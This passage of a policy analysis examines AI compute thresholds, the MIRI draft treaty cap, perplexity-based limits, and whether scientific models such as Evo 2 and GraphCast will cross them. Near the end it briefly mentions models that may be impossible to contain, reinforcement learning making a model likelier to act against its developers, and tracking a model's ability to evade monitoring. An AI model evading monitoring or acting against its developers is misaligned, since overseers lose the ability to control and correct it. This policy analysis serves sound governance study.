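Governments and companies are now paying to relieve the shortage of data. The largest effort is the Virtual Biology Initiative, which Biohub started in April 2026 to collect open data for models that predict how cells respond to drugs and other interventions. In October, its partners announced commitments worth $1.8 billion, as described in Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026):

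- **Biohub** is contributing $500 million. Of this, $400 million is for new measurement technology, such as microscopes that can image millions of cells in living tissue, and $100 million is for research elsewhere.
- **The US Department of Energy** plans to invest more than $500 million over five years in laboratory measurements, modelling and computation.
- **The US National Institutes of Health** will coordinate the contribution of datasets and other resources that cost the government more than $500 million to develop.
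- **Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta** are together investing $300 million. Isomorphic Labs is a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind's work on AlphaFold.

More than a quarter of the headline figure is therefore the cost of past research, not new spending. Most of the rest will go to producing data rather than training models. This data could still raise training compute indirectly, since a shortage of suitable data is one of the main reasons not to train larger models. But new instruments take time to build, and the Department of Energy's contribution is spread over five years, so the effect may not be visible until 2028 or later.

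The department's contribution is part of the Genesis Mission, a multi-agency US programme that the White House launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It gives researchers access to automated laboratories, powerful X-ray facilities and the department's exascale supercomputers. An exascale computer can perform at least 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in high-precision arithmetic. At that speed it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months and 10²⁶ in a little over three years. These supercomputers process the less precise numbers used in AI training several times faster, but many other scientists also need time on the machines.

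In late 2025, Biohub said it intended to expand its cluster to 10,000 AI chips by 2028. If these were all H100s running at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁶ in about ten months. Newer chips would be faster. Biohub could therefore soon train a biology model above the European threshold, but reaching the American one would occupy most of its cluster for much of a year.

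Private companies are also expanding their data. In March 2026, Basecamp Research (2026) announced a project to collect DNA from more than 100 million new species within two years, which would increase known genetic diversity a hundredfold. That is very ambitious for a company whose existing models used data from just over 1 million new species. But even a tenth of that growth could matter, because training a model the size of EDEN on ten times as much DNA would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

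Cost is unlikely to prevent the first scientific training run that reaches a threshold. Evo 2's training cost an estimated $9 million. At the same cost per FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost around $40 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP around $400 million. The smaller sum is less than a tenth of Biohub's contribution to the Virtual Biology Initiative, and the larger is most of it.

### How soon a crossing is likely

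For DNA and protein models, the main obstacle to a 10²⁵ FLOP training run is the lack of a good reason to do one. Several organisations have the chips and the money, or soon will, and nothing in the data makes such a run impossible. But the team behind ESM3 used less than a quarter as much compute to train its largest ESMC model as it used for ESM3, and that smaller model now supports a structure predictor as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Developers who can get results like these from better data and longer training of small models have less reason to use record amounts of compute.

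So a reasonable guess is that the first published sequence model above 10²⁵ FLOP will appear between 2027 and 2029. It is most likely to be a DNA model, because DNA is the most plentiful kind of biological data. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP before 2030 would require either a return to growth of 3.7 times a year or another jump like the one from Evo 1 to Evo 2, which this time would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

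Specialised models of proteins and weather will probably stay below 10²⁵ FLOP into the 2030s. Their training compute has further to grow before reaching that threshold, the experimental and historical records they train on grow slowly, and their developers keep making them more efficient. NTI notes that the newest version of RFdiffusion, a widely used protein design tool, runs about ten times faster than the previous one. Specialised models could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP much sooner, since a successor to AlphaFold 3 would reach it with only 25 times AlphaFold 3's training compute.

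## Will the thresholds stay where they are?

If lawmakers lower a threshold, a scientific model that was below it can end up above it. They would have to keep lowering any cap meant to hold general AI at a fixed level of ability, because developers need less compute each year to reach that level. For reporting thresholds, there is pressure to raise them, since the number of models above them is rising quickly. So far, the main thresholds in European and American law haven't changed.

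### A cap that has to fall

Researchers call the yearly fall in required compute algorithmic progress, though part of it comes from better training data. In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given ability had fallen about threefold a year. Their data ended in 2023 and covered only the main training run.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability on a combined benchmark score, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold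 a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

Ho calls the evidence shoddy. Many of the fitted lines are based on a few models, and one implied a 30,000-fold fall per year. His own earlier method falsely assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time.

The gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older language model design to match that design's run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less to match a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extended to 10²³ FLOP, the paper's results imply progress of only about 2.2-fold a year, though that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach's later response to Ho, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimated 1.6-fold a year for models of a fixed size with fixed data.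 If much of the progress comes from scale, a ban on larger runs would slow it, and the cap could fall more slowly.

A falling cap changes the earlier formula for when a model reaches a threshold:

Years to threshold = log(headroom) ÷ (log(yearly fall of the cap) + log(yearly growth of the model))

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would be 4.4 times Evo 2's training compute. If governments set that cap today and cut it to a third of its level each year, it would fall to Evo 2's compute in about 1.4 years (log 4.4 ÷ log 3), even if nobody trained a larger biology model. If the training compute of the largest DNA models also grew 3.7-fold a year, it would reach the falling cap in about seven months. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

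| Starting point | Model growth per year | Cap falls 1.6-fold a year | Cap falls 3-fold a year | Cap falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | None | 3.2 years | 1.4 years | 8 months |
| Evo 2 | 1.5-fold | 1.7 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| Evo 2 | 3.7-fold | 10 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | None | 12 years | 5 years | 2.4 years |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2.2-fold | 4.4 years | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
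| GraphCast | None | 19 years | 8 years | 4 years |

A tenfold yearly cut would make even a model as small as GraphCast illegal to train by about 2031. The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is already below Evo 2's training compute. If that cap fell threefold a year, it would reach AlphaFold 3's level in about three years.

Governments would lower the threshold because general models had become more efficient, but scientists might benefit little from that efficiency. Ho attributes much of it to better text data, often written by other models. Such data wouldn't help a protein model trained on laboratory measurements.

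In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, accepts that governments would have to lower the threshold if developers could train dangerous models below it. He cites estimates that training efficiency improves 3- to 60-fold a year. Two parts of his plan could protect science. It restricts research that makes general AI more efficient, so the threshold would fall more slowly, and it allows some training "aimed at narrow, safe domains". Inspectors would then have to verify that a run approved for a weather model was actually training one.

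### Why the draft treaty starts at 10²⁴

The drafters would have preferred to limit abilities directly. But people can only test a model's abilities once it exists, and MIRI argues that by then the model may be impossible to contain. So the draft limits compute, and MIRI gives three main reasons for setting the cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

1. **Nobody knows where the danger starts.** Researchers can predict how a model's prediction error falls with compute, but not which abilities will appear at a given error. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same.
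2. **The treaty would take time.** MIRI imagines that it would take effect one to two years after the proposal. With threefold yearly progress, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP after two years would match one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. With tenfold progress, it would match one that needed 10²⁶.
3. **Mistakes in one direction are worse.** MIRI thinks today's models may be close to dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, so it prefers a cap well below the frontier.

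The drafters call the numbers their current best guess and say the treaty's members could change them. They also acknowledge that setting the cap too low would sacrifice much of AI's value. But their three reasons all concern general AI, and none shows that a DNA or weather model becomes dangerous at 10²⁴ FLOP.

A reader of MIRI's explanation on LessWrong objected that politicians may regard the proposal as extreme, because the EU's threshold is ten times higher and California's is a hundred times higher. The reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI agreed and replied that it had focused on the safety analysis, which it hoped current regulators would also find useful.

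The thresholds in the laws also serve a different purpose from those in the treaty, because the laws were written on the assumption that AI development will continue, whereas the treaty is meant to stop it.

Another commenter raised the harder problem that no government could realistically enforce a low enough cap if someone could build superintelligent AI with 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 running at full speed performs in about 27 hours. A cap that low would also rule out every model in the earlier comparison, including GraphCast and AlphaGenome.

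### Pressure to raise reporting thresholds

A fixed reporting threshold applies to more models each year. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. Its estimates for 2030 range from 61 in a conservative scenario to 528 in an aggressive one.

The projection starts with the largest training run, whose compute depends on spending, chip prices and the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below that level roughly as it was in the past. In the central scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which requires a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. The conservative scenario assumes that spending levels off after companies finish the clusters they are already building.

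These figures leave out many models that a regulator might have to handle. Epoch AI counts a main training run only once, however many versions a company later makes from it, and includes only models it considers notable. At the lower level of 10²³ FLOP, it knew of at least 324 models in 2025 but classed only 156 as notable.

Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise their thresholds. Heim and Koessler give other reasons for raising them. Experience may show that models just above the line are harmless. As chips become cheaper, start-ups and universities can afford larger runs, so the same rule affects organisations with fewer lawyers and engineers.

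Better algorithms make it harder to decide where to set a threshold. They let models do more with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. They also let more small developers build capable models, so lowering it would burden many more of them. A government could reasonably raise its reporting threshold in the same year that a treaty body lowered its cap. A higher reporting threshold would leave specialised scientific models even further below it.

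### How the numbers can change

The EU can change its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without going through the full legislative process. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the EU's member states can block.

The Act doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it. But the threshold is meant to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that standard rises as the frontier advances. The clause also mentions more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler think this may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips affect who can afford a training run but not the capabilities of a model trained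 with a given number of FLOP.

The 10²³ FLOP criterion for general-purpose models is easier to change, since the Commission can revise its own guidelines.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definition of a frontier model, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department can't change the 10²⁶ threshold on its own, so any change needs a new law.

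When lawmakers amended the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act in 2026, they left the compute thresholds alone.

### Is training compute the right measure?

Some critics would replace fixed FLOP thresholds instead of adjusting them. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. She notes that small models often beat much larger ones, as when Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, which weakens this comparison. Her stronger points are that better data can replace compute, that a model can improve by computing for longer while it answers, and that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

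Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of newly released models, combined with an index of several risk measures. The effect on scientific models would depend largely on which models the regulator compared. Evo 2 would be far from the top among all large models, but if the regulator compared only biology models, the largest would always exceed the threshold, even if it was small and harmless.

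Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what the thresholds are for. They think regulators should use compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then test those models' abilities to decide what developers must do. Tests and risk estimates are better indicators of danger, but they are harder to carry out and come too late to be the first filter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, takes a similar view and adds that any threshold needs a procedure for updating it.

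This defence is harder to apply to a cap. If a filter flags a harmless model, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, whereas a cap would prevent the model from being trained. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on compute only if a developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. They also doubt that thresholds suit specialised biology tools, because data quality matters more for those tools and, in 2024, there was little evidence that they improve predictably with compute. Later studies of protein and weather models have strengthened that evidence, but they measured the models' accuracy rather than how dangerous they are.

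The Commission's 2025 guidelines address part of Hooker's complaint that the laws didn't say how to count FLOP. Heim and Koessler advised ignoring post-training, which they said usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run. That advice is now harder to defend, because reinforcement learning has since become a major source of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in the main training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

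### Limits based on text prediction

Those figures come from a proposal for measuring AI progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for common limits.

At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it assigned to the actual next token, the larger the penalty. The average penalty is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

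Pachocki expects major new abilities at values of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that developers commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to today's practice of checking a model's written reasoning.

The main advantage over a FLOP limit is that perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so nobody would have to lower the limit each time training became more efficient. That could soon matter a great deal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's results for 13 models on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

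However, comparing companies is difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's scores look better for the same text. Measuring the loss per character would remove much of this problem.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer answered with the company's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026) describes them in detail:

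- **It misses reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 yet scored only 137, against o3's 149. A loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **Developers could cheat cheaply.** They could train a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable.
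- **It would encourage more reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this stage carries a greater risk that a model will learn to act against its developers' intentions.

Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, supports the first of these with data from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

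Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would still welcome such a limit. They want independent auditors to look for cheating, and they want restrictions on research into better training, because companies could otherwise save up improvements and advance rapidly once the limit ended.

This measure works poorly for scientific models. GraphCast predicts temperatures and winds, so its errors are in degrees and metres per second, and it has no score for predicting text. Evo 2 has a perplexity, but for DNA. Random guessing gives a log-perplexity of 1.39 among DNA's four letters and 3.0 among the 20 amino acids. Neither figure can be used to judge how close a model is to a limit of 0.7 on computer code. ESM3's score would also depend on how much of each protein the testers hid.

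A limit on text prediction would therefore not cover specialised models, however much compute they used, unless regulators created a separate scale for each field. It would still apply to the general models that scientific tools such as C2S-Scale are built on, and to general models that now prove theorems.
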